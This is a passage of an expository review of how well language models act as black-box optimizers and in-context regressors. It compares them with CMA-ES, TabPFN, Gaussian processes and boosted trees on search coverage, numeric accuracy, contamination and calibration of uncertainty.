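L = ‖x₅₀ − x₁‖ / (‖x₂ − x₁‖ + ‖x₃ − x₂‖ + … + ‖x₅₀ − x₄₉‖)

A search that moves in a straight line has L = 1. A random walk of fifty points has an L of about 1/√50, or 0.14, because most of its steps cancel out.

| Problems | Coverage, language model | Coverage, CMA-ES | Straightness, language model | Straightness, CMA-ES |
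|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed functions | 35% | 45% | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Physical systems | 22% | 71% | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| BBOB, two variables | 26% | 37% | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| BBOB, five variables | 20% | 41% | 0.53 | 0.11 |

The language models typically moved in one direction through a small part of the search space, while CMA-ES moved back and forth over a larger part. The difference in coverage was greatest on the physical problems, where the models' local steps worked poorly.

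DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the one large exception. It covered 71% on the composed functions, far more than CMA-ES, and won 89 of the 100 problems. Coverage depends on the farthest point, so a few long jumps may have produced the 71%. Even so, the result shows that a language model does not have to search narrowly, and that the one that searched most widely on these problems also did best. On the physical problems, the same model covered only 14%.

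In a separate test of single decisions, Redko and colleagues evaluated ten random points on a two-variable sphere function, put them in the prompt and asked each model for five more. The next proposal was always near the best of the ten points rather than the most recent one. The models often mentioned gradients in their written reasoning, for example in a plan to approximate gradient descent by slightly varying the best point. They still proposed points near the best one when the prompt included "Optimize like Bayesian optimization!", although Bayesian optimization would also consider regions without any data.

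This test cannot show that the behaviour is a mistake, because the sphere function is a single bowl, and a searcher who suspected that would be right to stay near the lowest point. However, the prompt gave the models no reason to assume a bowl. Together with the narrow searches on the physical problems, the test suggests that the models tend to stay near the best point without adapting well to the problem. Redko and colleagues speculate that this tendency comes from training models to predict the most likely next token, since a small step from the best point is the most predictable reply.

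The habit also appears in practical work on GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. Redko and colleagues fixed the kernels' code and let gpt-oss-120b choose settings such as the number of threads, with 50 trials for each of 18 workloads. TPE found a faster setting than the model on 14 of them. For one type of calculation, 84% of the model's thread counts fell into the lowest part of the range, compared with 14% of TPE's. These variables had meaningful names, so the model's prior knowledge may have narrowed the search further.

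In related experiments, the models wrote the kernels themselves. They kept using the same few settings regardless of the input size in the prompt, and on some sizes the usual setting made the program up to 1.76 times slower than the best setting. Five rounds of feedback generally increased the share of correct programs in CUDA, a widely used language for GPU code, but reduced it in TVM IR, which is much rarer. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so unfamiliarity with the language may not be the only cause of the different results.

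### When staying close helps

Greedy search is a weakness when the best region lies outside the one being searched. But once a method has found a good region, it must refine its candidates, and models differ greatly in how well they do this. The 2026 trajectory study by Zhang and colleagues offers the most detailed evidence. In each run, the software picked parents from the best fifth of a population of solutions and prompted one of 15 models to improve them, repeating this for 30 generations. The eight tasks included planning routes through 30 and 60 cities, writing prompts, finding equations for physical oscillations and devising rules for packing items into bins.

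Models that were better at solving a task in a few attempts were not always better at improving a solution. Mistral-24B-Instruct, a mid-sized model, averaged 42.8 when it answered without a search and 81.6 at the end of one. GPT-4o started higher, at 53.3, but finished lower, at 77.4.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the difference in the models' individual steps. They measured how far each new solution was from its parents and how often new solutions were better than their parents, which they call the local refinement rate. Models that took larger steps tended to finish with worse solutions. But step size no longer mattered once the analysis accounted for the refinement rate, which strongly predicted the final score. Large steps seem to be harmful only because they rarely produce an improvement.

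This relationship is partly built into the measurements, since a search that often produces better solutions will naturally end with a better one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which a weaker refiner wrote an increasing share of each generation. As that share grew, the results for routes and bin packing became steadily worse, while the effect on prompts was smaller and less consistent. The two models in each pair had similar scores without a search, which makes refinement a plausible cause, but they may also have differed in other ways.

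The variables in all eight tasks have meaning, and most of the models date from 2024. More importantly, the study compares language models only with one another. It shows that models that refine solutions well beat those that wander, but it doesn't show whether either kind explores enough. The software also kept a population of solutions, so the search didn't depend on a single starting point.

Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, examines a different kind of greed. In these experiments, the word refers to the rule for accepting a candidate, not to where the candidate lies. A greedy rule keeps a new candidate only if it is better than the current one. Simulated annealing, the alternative, sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that the search can cross a barrier. For a score that should be as high as possible, the probability is

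P(accept) = exp((new score − current score) / T)

The temperature T, which is unrelated to the temperature used to draw tokens, falls during the run. In one of Li's tasks, T started at 0.054, and a candidate that got one more of the 114 validation cases wrong scored about 0.009 lower. The rule would accept this candidate with a probability of exp(−0.009/0.054), or about 85%, in the first round and with a lower probability later.

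Li used Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that could run code and read detailed error reports, and ran each method three times. When the agent wrote rules to recognize breast cancer, the greedy method classified 95.9% of the test cases correctly after an average of 3.3 rounds, while simulated annealing reached 94.1% after 6.7 rounds. When the agent tuned 12 settings of XGBoost, a widely used prediction program, the greedy method reached a test score of 0.9314 after about 13 evaluations, and annealing reached 0.9313 after about 28.

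Li's explanation is that annealing can help only if the model proposes candidates on both sides of a barrier. If all its proposals lie in the same familiar region, accepting worse ones wastes evaluations. The XGBoost runs fit this account, since they all ended with similar, conventional settings, even when three copies of the agent were told to search in different directions. CMA-ES found an unusual combination that none of them tried and scored 0.9317 with 50 evaluations. That advantage is too small to matter, because Li notes that three runs cannot reliably separate differences below about 0.005, and the whole range from the default settings to the best result is only 0.0025.

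These results support greedy acceptance when the model's first proposals are good, as they are for named settings of well-known software. They cannot show that greedy acceptance is safe for unknown functions, where the first proposals may be in the wrong region. Li's account implies that it is not, because an optimum outside the familiar region would stay out of reach under either rule.

More exploration doesn't always help. The tree search by Redko and colleagues covered 96% of the space on the physical problems and still lost to the plain language model by 46 to 54. It spent most of its budget exploring and rarely refined what it found, which Redko and colleagues partly blame on their choice of settings. CMA-ES did better with less coverage. Overall, the evidence suggests that language models can be good at the late stage of a search but weak at deciding when to leave a region. For an unfamiliar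 function, it therefore makes sense to start with widely spread points from another source and check later whether the model's proposals have all clustered in one place.

### More variables

The language model results were clearly worse with five variables than with two. CMA-ES does not have this difficulty. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, CMA-ES had an average relative improvement on four BBOB functions of 0.986 with two variables, 0.998 with five and 0.997 with ten, on a scale where 1 is the highest value it reached.

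A language model could struggle with more variables because it searches badly or because it cannot write long lists of numbers accurately. Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, provide evidence on the second possibility. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview the complete formula and all the numbers for each problem, so the task was not black-box optimization, and the models could in principle calculate the answer without trying any candidates.

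In the main problem, a transmitter divides a limited amount of power P among K channels. Channel i has a noise level fᵢ and receives power xᵢ, and the aim is to maximize the total data rate:

log₂(1 + x₁/f₁) + … + log₂(1 + x_K/f_K), with x₁ + … + x_K ≤ P

The optimal solution divides the power the way water fills a vessel with an uneven floor. Each channel whose noise fᵢ is below a common water level μ receives power μ − fᵢ, and the others receive none. With noise levels of 1, 2 and 6 and a total power of 5, the water level is 4 and the channels receive 3, 2 and 0. A conventional program finds the solution almost instantly, even with hundreds of channels.

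Guo and Bereyhi tested 30 random problems of each size. An answer was valid if it had the right format and length and stayed within the power limit. In a single attempt, o4-mini gave valid answers to about half the problems with 90 channels. Gemini gave valid answers to more than half the problems at sizes up to 170 channels and more than a third at sizes up to 400, but none of its answers was optimal at 190 channels or more.

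At smaller sizes, many invalid answers had the right pattern but used slightly too much power. In one example with 150 channels and a power limit of 60, o4-mini allocated 60.45 and Gemini 60.01. As the lists grew longer, the most common error became giving the wrong number of entries.

A less familiar problem was harder. The task was to find the point closest to a given one, subject to several constraints, including an equation that had to hold almost exactly. Guo and Bereyhi tested only Gemini on it and allowed up to five attempts. With a tolerance of 0.001, Gemini found a valid answer to 93% of the problems with 30 variables but only 13% of those with 60. Its valid answers were usually optimal, so precise arithmetic was a greater obstacle than finding the right approach.

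Feedback on errors helped the models give valid answers to larger problems. After each failed attempt, the software returned a description of the error, such as too many entries in the list or too much total power. If the answer was valid but not optimal, the software returned its value with a prompt for a better one. With up to five attempts at each instance of the power problem, o4-mini gave valid answers to more than half of the instances with up to 130 channels, and Gemini gave valid answers to more than 90% of those with 200.

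Some of this gain may come from the extra attempts alone. If each of five independent attempts has a one-in-three chance of being valid, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. With 200 channels, Gemini's single attempts succeeded at least one time in three. Isolating the effect of the feedback would require comparing five attempts with feedback to five fresh attempts. The software also compared each answer with the known optimum to decide when to stop, which is impossible in a real black-box problem.

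Ordinary code could correct some of these errors without another model call. If an allocation adds up to 60.45 instead of 60, multiplying every entry by 60/60.45 brings it within the limit. But code cannot determine which number is missing from a list that is too short.

These models could often write dozens of numbers correctly, so answer length is unlikely to explain why the models tested by Redko and colleagues lost with only five variables. A more likely reason is that 50 points leave most of a five-dimensional space unexplored, and a search that follows one direction from its best point reveals little about the rest.

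## Can it fit a regression from examples in its prompt?

So far, the evidence about search has come from the points that language models propose. Asking a model to predict the score of an untried point tests more directly what it can learn from a history. This is regression, predicting a number from known examples, and a model that does it well could serve as the surrogate in a search.

The procedure involves no training. The software writes each example as text, with the inputs first and the output last, then adds a new input and leaves its output blank. The model completes the text with a number. The prompt below reuses the four points from the earlier worked example.

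```
Estimate the last output. Reply with a number only.

x1: 0    x2: 0     Output: 15.13
x1: 4    x2: -3    Output: 3.33
x1: 5    x2: 0     Output: 3.13
x1: 2    x2: -1    Output: 2.93
x1: 4    x2: -1    Output:
```

The correct answer is 0.13. A model that copied the output of the nearest point, (5, 0), would predict 3.13, and one that averaged all four outputs would predict 6.13. To get 0.13, a model would have to infer that the output is the squared distance from a hidden point. If the columns had names such as "sugar" and "salt" and the output was a cookie's rating, a model could also use information about cookies from its training. Researchers disagree about how much fitting a function, copying neighbours and recalling facts each contribute to the models' predictions.

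### How the model writes a number

The model writes its answer from left to right, so the first token usually settles the rough size of the number before later tokens add detail. This can distort the answer. Suppose a model writes one digit per token and gives 19 a probability of 40%, and 20, 21 and 22 a probability of 20% each. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so it picks 2 as the first digit, with a probability of 60%. The model then gives an answer half as likely as 19.

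Ordinary training doesn't reward near misses either. If the correct next token is 7, the penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to 7, not on whether the rest went to 6 or 1. A prompt that allows only a number as the reply also makes the task harder, because the model must do all its calculation before it writes the first digit. Reasoning models can write out intermediate steps first.

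Rounding numbers shortens the prompt but loses information. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) rounded all inputs and outputs to two decimals, partly because some models of the time could take only a few thousand tokens. As a result, on one noise-free linear problem, linear regression missed by 0.12 on average when it should have been exact. Rounding alone would produce an error of about 0.125, because it shifts an input by 0.0025 on average and the average weight in these problems was 50. With five decimals on two harder functions, GPT-4 still ranked above many classical methods.

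Extra decimals don't seem to make newer models less accurate. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) rounded the inputs of 11 datasets to one, four or eight decimals, and the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 stayed the same. Their task was classification, though, so the model had to read long numbers but not write them.

The scale of the output can matter more. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, had models predict molecular energies between roughly −500 and −2,500. GPT-5's predictions followed the true values much more closely after the team flipped the sign and rescaled the energies to between 0 and 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 improved less. The team made both changes at once, so either the minus sign or the size of the numbers could have been the problem. Users can make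 the same change to any objective and reverse it afterwards without losing information.

### The first broad test

Vacareanu and colleagues gave each method 50 examples and asked for the 51st output, repeating this with 100 random datasets for each problem. The language models all received the same untuned prompt, which named the columns only "Feature 0", "Feature 1" and so on. The problems came in four groups:

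- Six linear functions of one to three variables, some of which had no effect on the output.
- Three standard test functions by the statistician Jerome Friedman, such as √(x₁² + (x₂x₃ − 1/(x₂x₄))²).
- Five new formulas, written for the study so that the models were unlikely to have seen them.
- Two functions computed by neural networks with random weights.

On a linear problem where only one of three variables mattered, Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14, almost as low as linear regression's 0.12. GPT-4's was 2.26. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, had an error of 2.58. A random forest, which averages many separate trees, had an error of 5.32.

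The table shows each method's average rank among all the methods in the study (lower is better). Polynomial regression here is linear regression with squares and products of the variables as extra inputs.

| Method | Linear | Friedman | New formulas | Random networks | All 16 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial regression | 2.5 | 3.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.7 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 8.0 |
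| Linear regression | 1.2 | 16.0 | 25.8 | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 13.3 |
| Gradient boosting | 24.8 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 8.5 | 15.0 |
| Random forest | 31.5 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31.8 | 28.7 | 32.8 | 40.5 | 32.6 |
| Average of the examples | 48.5 | 43.0 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 41.1 |

Claude 3 Opus came second overall because it did well on three very different groups, whereas linear regression excelled only where the function was linear. Gradient boosting uses trees, which approximate a sloping line with steps, so the six linear problems lowered its overall ranking. On the random networks, the language models lost their advantage, and Llama 2 ranked below a method that always predicted the average.

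The study ran the classical methods with default settings and left out two important competitors. The Gaussian process is the usual surrogate in Bayesian optimization, and TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on artificial tables to predict a row's missing output from the other rows. The study therefore shows that a language model could do regression without training, but not that it was the best choice for a small dataset.

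Accuracy generally improved with more examples, and GPT-4 kept improving up to 500, the largest number in the study. Across five functions and 13 dataset sizes, GPT-4 beat the random forest in 92% of cases, gradient boosting in 51% and polynomial regression in 40%.

Vacareanu and colleagues also added up each model's errors as the number of examples grew. This total rises in a straight line if the error stays constant and flattens if the error falls. For both Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, a flattening curve fit best on six of seven functions. The exception was Friedman's first function, which has five variables. Gradient boosting's curve flattened there, so the examples contained information that the language models failed to use. These curves average only three runs, so they are less certain than the rankings.

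### Fitting or copying?

Vacareanu and colleagues tested whether the models got these results by finding similar examples and copying or averaging their outputs. They compared the models with 70 versions of the nearest-neighbour method, which does this, varying the number of neighbours, the distance measure and whether closer neighbours counted for more. Claude 3 Opus was more accurate than all 70 on every function.

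Garnelo and Czarnecki found a much closer resemblance to copying. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt with 60 labelled points in the plane and had it label a 20-by-20 grid, for 20 patterns such as spirals and checkerboards. The model gave the same label as the nearest example on 91.0% of the grid, and the same label as a Gaussian process that relied mainly on nearby points on 91.6%. The model and the Gaussian process disagreed mostly near class borders and in other ambiguous areas. Some of their agreement elsewhere is simply because both were right.

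The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. When the answer is one of a few labels, the label of a nearby point is usually a good guess, and there may be no simple formula to find. When the answers are noise-free numbers, a formula can be far more accurate than the value of any neighbour. The random forest roughly averages similar examples, and its error on the three-variable linear problem was 5.32. Claude 3 Opus could hardly have reached its error of 0.14 that way.

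The models' own explanations don't settle the question. For one of the new formulas, Claude 3 Opus wrote that it would fit a straight line, got the line wrong and predicted 40.69. When the prompt allowed only a number, it predicted 30.91, close to the correct value of 30.86. On another problem, it wrote out a linear formula and gave the result as 436.6, close to the true 434.5. The formula gives 4,070.7, so the answer can't have come from the written calculation.

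### When names help

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, separated recall from learning by changing the prompt. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on three real datasets: Indian students' chances of admission to graduate school, medical insurance costs in the United States, and the prices of used Toyotas and Maseratis. The models received 10, 30 or 100 examples with up to three columns and predicted the outputs of 300 other rows.

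In one version of the prompt, the columns had their real names, such as "Mileage", and in another they were numbered features. A control version kept the real names but replaced the outputs with random numbers. The control gave the worst results, and the damage grew with the number of examples. Random outputs would have done little harm if the models relied only on recall, so the models did learn from the outputs.

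Real feature names helped most when there were only 10 examples. With names, the language models generally beat both a random forest and ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small. By 100 examples, all the methods performed similarly. When Nafar and colleagues falsely relabelled "Smoker" as "Married", the predictions were no better than with numbered features.

Real names made almost no difference on the admissions data, apparently because the models knew little about the subject. Without examples, their estimates were mostly no better than predicting the average, even though the prompt gave them the average and the typical spread. Descriptive variable names should therefore help a search most in the first few dozen evaluations, and only in a field that the model knows.

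Prior knowledge can also conflict with the examples. Busch and colleagues tested nine models on three molecular properties, with 0, 60 and 1,000 examples. In 19 of 27 cases, predictions were worse with 60 examples than with none, and in 21 cases they were better with 1,000 than with 60. They suggest that 60 examples were too few to correct the models' wrong assumptions. However, the prompts without examples asked for an immediate answer, while the others told the model to find similar molecules and take a weighted average of their values. That method may itself have been less accurate than the models' immediate answers.

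To remove the benefit of prior knowledge, Busch and colleagues hid the name of the property, rescaled its values and replaced every character in the text codes that describe the molecules. With 1,000 examples, this disguise lowered the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions and the true values only from 0.96 to 0.92 for solubility in water, but from 0.72 to 0.35 for lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. Language models still learned from the examples alone, but on the fully disguised tasks none clearly beat ridge regression, a very simple classical method, applied to counts of the characters.

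### The order of the examples

Nafar and colleagues found that sorting the examples by output made predictions worse, especially with 100 examples. Predictions were too high on average when the outputs rose through the prompt and too low when they fell. The models seem to have partly continued the pattern in the list instead of using the relationship between inputs and outputs.

OPRO and similar methods sort the history from worst to best, and that order would bias an estimate of a new candidate's score. A system that uses the same model to propose candidates and predict their scores should shuffle the history before asking for predictions.

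### Had the models seen the data before?

Good results on a public dataset mean little if the answers were in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Vacareanu and colleagues checked for it in several ways. On their five new formulas, Claude 3 Opus had the best average rank of all the methods. They also added the names of Friedman's functions to the prompts of three models, which should help a model that had memorized them. Claude 3 Opus's error on the second function fell from 6.4 to 5.4, but GPT-4's rose from 32.8 to 39.1, and none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

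Nafar and colleagues were not convinced. They object that Friedman's functions are well known and that common expressions closely approximate the new ones. Their example is a wavy curve that roughly follows a straight line:

y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100), for x between 0 and 100

This example is weak because Claude 3 Opus must have picked up the waves as well as the line y = x. The waves take the curve up to 13 away from that line, and the model ranked first on it, above linear regression. The broader worry is harder to dismiss, because all the language models did worse on the random networks than on functions built from familiar operations, although those networks may also have been harder to learn.

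Nafar and colleagues suspect that language models can recognize columns of numbers even without their names. In their tests with unnamed columns, how much an added column helped the models didn't match its importance, except on the admissions data, which the models were least likely to have seen. This is indirect evidence, since a model could use a minor column well for other reasons.

For a sharper test of classification, Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every row of one class from the examples and then asked about the missing rows. A method that learns only from the prompt can't name a class that isn't there, and all eight classical methods scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the original labels almost perfectly on the famous breast cancer and iris flower datasets, and largely recovered them on two more.

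To test for memorization in regression, Busch and colleagues counted how many predictions matched the true values in the first three significant digits. Without any examples, the nine models reproduced 95% to 100% of a list of atomic weights, which they had clearly memorized. On the three molecular datasets, all published before 2018, they matched fewer than 0.4% of the values, about as few as on data published after their training. That rules out exact recall of most values, but the models may still have remembered some of them roughly.

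Each dataset therefore has to be checked for contamination. *The Illusion of Replacement (2026)* reports contamination in four of eight widely used tabular benchmarks.

### Results on real tables

Vacareanu and colleagues got less consistent results on five real datasets than on formulas. Claude 3 Opus ranked fourth in predicting both house prices and the behaviour of a servo motor, but 17th on film earnings and 24th on a medical dataset, where it did worse than always predicting the average.

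*Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?* (Pavlidis, Perifanis and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on two of the same datasets. The diabetes data contain ten measurements for each of 442 patients, and the output is how far the disease has progressed after a year. The servo data describe 167 motor configurations by four settings. The table gives the average error and R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output, and negative for anything worse.

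| Method | Diabetes, error | Diabetes, R² | Servo, error | Servo, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 42.8 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 44.9 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 43.5 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| TabPFN | 40.4 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.0 | −0.17 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| o3 | 93.8 | −1.41 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 0.82 | −0.21 |
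| GPT-5 Thinking | 61.9 | −0.24 | 0.35 | 0.89 |

TabPFN was the most accurate method on both datasets. On the diabetes data, every language model that gave a result did worse than predicting the average, and GPT-5 without extended reasoning gave no result because the prompt was too long. On the smaller servo data, reasoning cut GPT-5's error by more than half, enough to beat linear regression and LightGBM, but o3, which is also a reasoning model, did not do as well. Pavlidis and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

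*TabXLLM* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test, on 21 real regression datasets with 32 examples from each. Six of seven general language models had average normalized errors between 0.196 and 0.275, and the seventh, a version of DeepSeek-R1, had 1.07. Errors were lower for XGBoost (0.174), LightGBM (0.125), CatBoost (0.119) and TabPFN (0.112). Larger language models weren't always better, since Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters did better than Qwen3 with 235 billion.

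The examples also helped the language models surprisingly little. Even though the prompts included the column names, the error of the original DeepSeek-R1 only fell from 0.233 without examples to 0.225 with 32. This seems to contradict the success Nafar and colleagues had with 10 to 30 examples that included column names, but they had picked the three most informative columns of each dataset, and they compared the models with ridge regression and a random forest, not with boosted trees or TabPFN.

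With even fewer examples, a language model can match other methods. On one dataset in *FORESTLLM (2026)*, a prompting method called P2T had an error of 0.190 with four examples, against 0.192 for TabPFN and 0.224 for XGBoost. With 16 examples, P2T's error was 0.194, while TabPFN's had fallen to 0.165 and XGBoost's to 0.193. This fits the other evidence that prior knowledge gives a language model a good start, but other methods learn more from each additional example.

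GPT-5, released in 2025, is the newest language model in these regression comparisons, so they don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do. TabPFN is still the standard a newer model would have to meet, since it also needs only the examples and no task-specific training.

### More columns and more rows

Additional columns appear to be the greater obstacle. Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced the columns of wide datasets with 1, 2, 4, 8 or more random mixtures of them. More mixtures preserve more of the original information, and the eight classical methods stayed level or improved as the number grew. Claude Opus 4.6 got worse, and from about 16 columns on, it did no better than always choosing the most common class on most datasets. The same happened when they spread two-dimensional patterns over up to 64 columns, which neither adds nor removes information.

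The model could read wide tables. When one of up to 60 columns contained the answer, it copied that column almost without error. It had difficulty combining many columns into one prediction. Random mixtures make this especially hard because they spread the useful information over every column, whereas two or three columns may be enough in an ordinary table. Both researchers also wrote the white paper for Nexus, a rival model built for tables. They tested only one language model in this way and did not let it run code.

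The regression evidence is consistent with this. In a side experiment by Vacareanu and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus lost to both gradient boosting and the random forest when three of ten variables mattered, though it had beaten both methods on all the smaller linear problems. When five of the ten mattered, it beat them again but trailed linear methods. *TabGemma (2025)*, a language model with further training on tables, also did worse relative to its competitors as the number of rows and columns grew.

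Very long tables don't fit in a prompt. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that 100,000 rows with 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens, or $80 per attempt at the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Specialized models don't have this limit. *TabPFN-3 (2026)* reports that its model outperformed boosted trees on datasets with at least a million training rows.

In black-box optimization, the limit on columns matters more than the limit on rows, because a history rarely has more than a few hundred entries but many tuning problems have ten or more settings. A model that predicts well from three settings may not do so from twelve. A simple safeguard is to hide some of the scores in the history, have the language model predict them, and compare its errors with those of a Gaussian process or TabPFN. Choosing experiments also requires a measure of how uncertain each prediction is, so low errors alone would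 not be enough.

### Models trained for regression

Language models trained specifically for regression, such as OmniPred (2024) and the text-to-text model of Akhauri and colleagues (2025), can do much better, but their results don't show what a model without that training can do. Cai and colleagues built TabXLLM from a Qwen3 base model with 8 billion parameters, which allows a direct comparison with the general-purpose Qwen3 model of the same size. They trained it on other tables with a reward that depended on how close the predicted number was to the true one, which ordinary next-token training doesn't provide. They also shuffled the columns during training so that the model would learn to ignore their order. On the 21 regression datasets, with the same 32 examples in the prompt, TabXLLM's error was 0.111, about the same as TabPFN's, while the general-purpose Qwen3 model's was 0.217.

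## Can its predictions and uncertainties choose the next experiment?

An acquisition function chooses the next experiment using predictions and estimates of how wrong they might be. Without these estimates, the search tends to stay near the data it already has. A Gaussian process supplies them, but a language model normally outputs a single number, so the software needs another way to obtain a range of plausible values.

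### From one number to a distribution

The simplest way is to send the same prompt several times at a temperature above 0 and treat the replies as samples. Suppose the aim is to minimize an objective, the best score so far is 2.5, and five replies about one candidate are 2.1, 2.6, 3.0, 3.4 and 1.9. Expected improvement averages how far the replies fall below 2.5, counting zero for those that don't:

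(0.4 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.2

The average reply is 2.6, which is worse than the best score, so a search that ranked candidates only by their averages would reject this candidate and prefer one whose five replies were all 2.4. But the second candidate's expected improvement is only 0.1, because its replies give it no chance of being much better than the best score.

A good choice depends on the spread being accurate. If the replies about the first candidate had the same average but half the spread (2.35, 2.6, 2.8, 3.0 and 2.25), its expected improvement would drop to 0.08 and the search would choose the safe candidate instead. Overconfidence can therefore make a search greedier.

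The other way is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. Suppose it gives "3" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, the decimal point 0.99 as the next, and "7" 0.3 after that. The probability of writing "3.7" is then

0.6 × 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.178

If the model assigns a probability of 0.178 to numbers that begin with 3.7, which run from 3.7 up to 3.8, dividing by the interval's width of 0.1 gives a probability density of 1.78. The software can compare this density with those from wider or narrower intervals. Repeating the calculation for other intervals builds up the whole distribution without random sampling error, but it only works if the model's provider reveals token probabilities.

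Both ways take many model calls when there are hundreds of candidates to compare. To reduce the number of calls, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained small networks to estimate the distribution from the internal activations of Llama 2 7B before it had written any digits (*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*). One such network predicted the next value of a series as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 samples from the model. Its 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's own samples on artificial series, but only 82% on kinds of real data that were missing from its training. Even a network that matched the model's samples perfectly would only reproduce the model's uncertainty, which may itself be wrong.

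### Distributions that respond to text

*LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024) used both methods to turn open-weight models into probabilistic predictors. It compared Mixtral 8×7B with a Gaussian process on 12 functions of one variable, scoring each model by the probability density it assigned to the true value. This score penalizes a prediction most when it is both wrong and confident. Mixtral did better on 10 of the 12 functions. On an S-shaped curve, its typical error was larger than the Gaussian process's (0.51 against 0.37), but its density score was much better, probably because the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates were sometimes far too small. The Gaussian process used a single standard kernel, and a better-suited one might have narrowed the gap.

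A plain-language description can also change the predicted distribution, which is hard to do with a kernel. Requeima and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B the same two data points with different descriptions and had it continue the series. When the prompt described the series as daily temperatures in Montreal from January, about half of the predictions moved below zero. For May, they moved above zero. For a share price, all the predictions were positive. The text didn't always outweigh the data. For monthly rainfall in San Diego, the model got the seasonal trend right, but its median prediction stayed too close to the two artificial points.

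During a search, an engineer could tell the model in one sentence that a yield can't exceed 100% or that a sensor saturates. Requeima and colleagues ran one optimization test, on six common test functions. Llama 2 7B did at least as well as Optuna in fewer trials, though it may have seen these functions in training.

For several points, the model can predict each value separately or add each prediction to the prompt before making the next. The second approach gave better results because it captures how the values depend on one another. But its predictions vary with the order of the points, even though the order should make no difference.

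### Does the model update like a Bayesian?

Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. If that were true, a language model's uncertainty would have much the same justification as a Gaussian process's. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a consequence of this idea that can be checked without knowing the model's prior.

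Suppose a coin has landed heads in 7 of 10 flips. A Bayesian who initially considered every bias equally likely puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 8/12, or 2/3. That chance would become 9/13 after another head and 8/13 after a tail. The average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is exactly 2/3. Imagining a flip can't change the prediction on average, because it adds no data. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

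Falck and colleagues gave models 50 outcomes of a biased coin, had them generate more, and checked whether their predictions drifted. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian over 25 generated outcomes, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Drift was more common over 100 outcomes. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even over a short continuation, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian reference in other settings.

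They also checked how quickly the models' uncertainty about the coin's bias shrank. Quadrupling the number of flips should roughly halve it. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few flips. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the correct rate.

Without the martingale property, a search mainly loses a sound way to separate uncertainty that more data can reduce from noise that it can't. A Bayesian model separates the two, but a spread of replies from a language model mixes them. If tasters disagree about every cookie, predictions of a recipe's next rating should vary widely even after dozens of batches. Another batch of that recipe would teach the bakers little, whereas a recipe nobody has tried could teach them a lot.

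*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that exact Bayesian updating doesn't describe current models, but argues that their predictions can still stay close to a Bayesian's. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. They drew functions from a Gaussian process and used a Gaussian process with the same kernel as the standard. The errors of Qwen3 models generally approached that standard as the number of examples grew to 49. These were errors in single predictions, so they don't show whether the models' uncertainty was equally close.

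### How good are the uncertainties?

A method is well calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the truth about 90% of the time. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several modern models for 99% intervals around rough numerical estimates. On average, the intervals contained the right answer only 65% of the time. They restored 99% coverage by using questions with known answers to adjust the intervals, a technique called conformal prediction. This is harder early in a search, because the standard form of the technique needs at least 99 known answers to guarantee 99% coverage, and because the next candidate is often chosen to be unlike those already tried.

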